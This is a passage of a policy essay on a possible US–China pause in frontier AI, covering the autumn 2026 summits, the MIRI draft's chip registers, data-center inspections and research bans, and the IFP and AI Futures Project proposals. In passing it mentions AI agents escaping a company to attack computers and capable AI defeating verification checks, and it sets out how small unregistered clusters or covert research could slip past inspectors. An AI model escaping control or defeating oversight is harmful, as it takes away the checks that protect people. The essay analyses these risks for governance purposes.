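Bessent predicts what China would do and assumes that continuing research keeps the United States ahead. Christiano's argument about theft is a reason to doubt that assumption, because China could also advance by stealing the results of that research. Bessent's objection is stronger against a pause lasting years, since Chinese developers could overtake American ones in that time without stealing anything.

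His prediction about China may be right, but even if China would refuse to pause while the United States races, it could still agree to a pause that bound both countries. The reported results of the autumn talks do not suggest that either government proposed such a pause.

### What China has said and what the talks produced

China's president, Xi Jinping, has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. He did so at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and again in Shenzhen in November. These statements and the warning about an intelligence explosion in the Communist Party's theory journal suggest that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously. But Xi's phrase doesn't commit China to slowing down. Amodei also wants humans to stay in control but rejects a pause.

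Roytburg (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China has meanwhile been courting other countries with open-source AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no government can take them back, so this policy would make a later pause harder to enforce.

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The summit ended on 25 September without a binding AI agreement. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

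A day later both governments announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The channel would be useful if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, but it would not let either government check what the other's developers were training.

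Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, three days after Patel released his interview with Christiano. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

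The most specific result emerged the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Being "involved" could mean checking each target an AI system selects or only approving the full list. Even a precise agreement on military use would not restrict how companies develop AI.

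### How inspectors could check a pause

Each country would need to know that the other had stopped. The MIRI draft describes how they could check, starting with the chips.

**Counting chips.** Each country would have 120 days to find every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would move these chips into declared facilities and register their type, number and location. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center, which is feasible because few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that makes a machine needed to produce them.

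*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips, because hidden data centers are hard to find. According to rough estimates in the MIRI draft, a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They might miss one with 1,000, and a site with fewer than 100 could be very difficult to find.

The draft assumes an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that speed, a developer would need about 39,000 of these chips to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, and an agency would probably notice that many. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the largest the draft would allow, would need only about 390 chips to finish in the same time, and a government could easily hide those without a register of chips.

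**Monitoring data centers.** Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips are doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to check that the results match. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so a data center with slow connections could serve customers but not train a large model. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

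Chips that report on their own use would make much of this unnecessary, but secure versions might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site.

Before starting a medium-sized training run, a developer would hand over its code, data and an estimate of the computing power the run would use. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the facility, would each have to approve the run in writing.

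The draft would protect people who report violations, since someone who works at a secret project may be the only person able to reveal it. It would give them anonymous ways to report, cancel any contract that forbade them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum abroad. If a report seemed credible, inspectors could demand access to the site within 24 hours.

The United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of their own sites, because these inspections need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first members would be those two countries. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries could keep using their own spies and satellites. But a government that was hiding something might accept the suspicion to keep inspectors from finding proof.

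Capable AI could weaken all these checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that it may be very difficult to design checks that such systems cannot defeat.

### Why better methods are harder to check

Under the draft, anyone could use 16 H100s without telling an inspector. Together they do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they could complete a run of 10²² operations in:

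10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds ≈ 7 days

A team with those chips could test a new training idea on a small model every week. Inspectors would see no change in power use and find no registered chips missing, and the result might be a few pages of notes. This is the kind of work Christiano most wants to stop. On the podcast, he said he would let developers continue the large runs that inspectors can see.

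Better methods would also make the permitted clusters more dangerous. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who wrote the draft, cite an estimate in a shorter 2026 version that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take 16 H100s about two years. If research continued at that rate, the same chips could reach the same ability much sooner:

| Years of further research | Time needed on 16 H100s |
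|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months |
| 2 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 9 days |

A single breakthrough could have a similar effect without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, which would cut two years to less than four months. They therefore think a limit on training cannot last unless governments also restrict research.

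To verify compliance with a ban on research, inspectors would have to monitor people. The draft suggests interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in organizations whose work is close to the banned research. The leading developers employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and the number essential to frontier models is probably in the hundreds. Governments could monitor that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

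AI agents make this harder, because interviews with employees could miss much of what the agents do. The MIRI draft acknowledges that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing forbidden research. In August 2025, it was not clear to MIRI that existing models could do much to advance such research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that models now can, so inspectors would probably also have to monitor how companies use their finished models.

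Inspectors could partly solve this by looking for new methods when developers use them. Under the draft, medium-sized training runs could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would compare the code with the list. The same rule could apply to the larger runs that Christiano would allow. A team could still discover a better method in secret, but using it in a declared run would carry a high risk of being caught. This would remove much of the reason to look for one, though a secret method would still be valuable to a thief or to a country that planned to break the agreement.

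Governments could also limit how much computing power companies use for AI research, an approach Lifland's group favors. Inspectors can measure chips more easily than ideas, but they would still have to tell research from other work. A cap would also slow but not stop the search for better methods.

Both approaches would give inspectors access to information that Christiano wants to protect. If Chinese officials read an American developer's training code, they would learn its methods without having to steal them. The draft would require a log of who sees the code and forbid inspectors to take data away, but inspectors could still remember the methods. This leak would matter less while both countries kept the agreement, but if the agreement collapsed, China would know more than it did before.

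### The draft agreement

The MIRI draft would go much further than Christiano's proposal. It sets its limits by the number of operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the draft would stop developers from training even another model of that size. It would also ban research that made general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips and on training a model across many scattered sites. People could keep using existing models, and research on particular uses such as drug discovery could continue.

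The draft covers both the larger models that Christiano mentioned in his Toronto lectures and the better methods he mentioned in his podcast interview. Its pause would last much longer than he suggested, possibly for decades, because it is meant to prevent superintelligence until researchers know how to align it, and better security alone would not end it.

A country that found a violation would normally begin with sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. If those failed, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or destroy the chips by military force. The other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. MIRI argues that stating this openly makes the threat more convincing. It seems unlikely that the United States or China would accept a strike on its own territory, especially since both have nuclear weapons, so the threat is more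 credible against smaller countries.

Scher and colleagues reply to several objections in the 2026 version:

- **Governments would never agree.** They admit that the political will does not exist, but think leaders who understood the danger would find it. They suggest starting with smaller steps that build trust.
- **It would help authoritarian governments.** Officials would be tracking chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that an uncontrolled race could concentrate far more power, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people.
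- **A shorter pause would be enough if AI did the alignment research.** They think this might work but call it an irresponsible gamble, since early systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not be trustworthy.
- **Countries that kept their chips could break out quickly.** They accept this risk so that people can go on using AI. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

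The last objection is the most serious for a halt in late 2026. MIRI wanted governments to act before anyone had trained AI that could automate much of AI research. A country that left the agreement now would have both its chips and AI systems that could help it catch up.

### Building the ability to halt

MIRI had argued for preparation earlier. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), it called for an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt dangerous AI work if it decided to. People who disagree about whether to halt could still agree to build one. The agenda lists about 400 research questions, such as which chips governments would have to watch, and rates the dangers of four possible futures:

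| Future | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Harmful values or rulers becoming permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These are MIRI's judgments. The future in which countries threaten each other with sabotage conflicts with Christiano's plan because it is stable only if each country can see and damage what its rivals are building. The security Christiano wants would make that future less stable.

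The Off Switch is close to what Christiano meant in Toronto by "infrastructure to slow down later". MIRI imagined building it first and halting later, but Christiano would slow down while people built it because he doubts they could finish in time otherwise.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, took the more gradual approach in August 2026, in response to the AI workers who had asked the government for tools to control the pace of AI research. It found the evidence on how much automation would speed up AI development uncertain, so most of its 23 recommendations are meant to be useful even if the danger turns out to be small.

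Several of IFP's proposals would help inspectors. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, funded with at least $84 million a year, to lead a group with industry that would develop verification technology and build a data center whose activities outsiders could fully check. Intelligence agencies would learn to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' help, and American officials would use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures together. IFP also wants federal agencies to write common guidelines for protecting model weights and test those guidelines in a government facility.

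IFP would let research continue for now, but have experts define which kinds of automated research are too dangerous and have developers move staff and chips elsewhere if they crossed that line. Under this plan, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The plan resembles the conditional commitments Christiano supported in 2023, but he now doubts that people would notice the danger in time to use them.

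IFP also wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, to give the United States more time and a stronger position in negotiations. These controls could make China less willing to cooperate. Washington tightened its chip limits just before the Shenzhen summit. The summit still produced a vague agreement on guardrails, so the controls have not prevented talks, though they may have limited what the talks could achieve.

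### Pausing first or waiting for China

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious. Lifland names the MIRI draft as an example of a deal the United States could seek. A more cautious government could keep developing AI while it negotiated and stop only once China had agreed to stop too.

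*Racing to Ruin*, a paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, presents a mathematical model that helps explain why neither side wants to move first. As Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes it in *Import AI 468*, the model involves two companies developing a technology that could destroy them both. If each can see clearly what the other is doing, each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. The company that stops first is gambling that its rival is rational and will quickly learn of its decision.

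In this model, the outcome depends on how much the companies trust each other. If they trust each other very little, they race until disaster. At a medium level of trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster, and better monitoring can make stopping less likely because each company loses less by waiting for proof. Monitoring helps again only once it is very fast. Governments have more goals than the companies in the model, but Bessent's remark fits the pattern. He was unwilling to stop because he expected China to continue, and Chinese officials could say the same about the United States.

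A pause by the United States could break this deadlock, at a price. The table assumes six months of talks and the growth rates used earlier:

| | The United States pauses first | The United States waits for China |
|---|---|---|
| During the talks | Only China improves its methods | Both countries improve their methods |
| Effect on the US lead | Shrinks by about 2.7 months | No change, unless China steals something |
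| If the talks succeed | Both stop, with less capable American AI | Both stop, with more capable AI |
| If the talks fail | The United States resumes with a smaller lead | The race continues without a pause |

The AI Futures Project proposes that, if talks fail after a pause, the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. Its pace would depend on how much of its lead remained. A country that began only three months ahead could hardly go slowly.

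China might also drag out the talks, since it would be catching up while they lasted. The United States could set a deadline or ask for early proof of good faith, such as a first register of Chinese chips. But Chinese negotiators could wait for a fixed deadline to pass.

Waiting for China avoids these losses but leaves the original danger in place. If Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is spread evenly over the year, there is about a one-in-six chance that it arrives during six months of talks. Inspections would also need to become more intrusive during the talks as AI did more of the research. If the talks failed, the United States would have kept its lead, but it would have more methods for China to steal and no pause in which to protect them.

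Pausing first therefore makes the most sense to someone who expects superintelligence soon, thinks theft is likely and believes China might respond. Someone who shares Erdil's slower forecast has time to negotiate first. Both have reason to start work on verification now, because both approaches require it and it does not use up the lead.

A pause to improve security, as Christiano proposes, could be worthwhile even if China refused to negotiate, provided that six months was long enough to make theft much harder. If American developers used the time to secure their models and methods, the United States would resume with a shorter lead but a better chance of keeping it. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, by contrast, the main benefit of stopping first is a deal with China.
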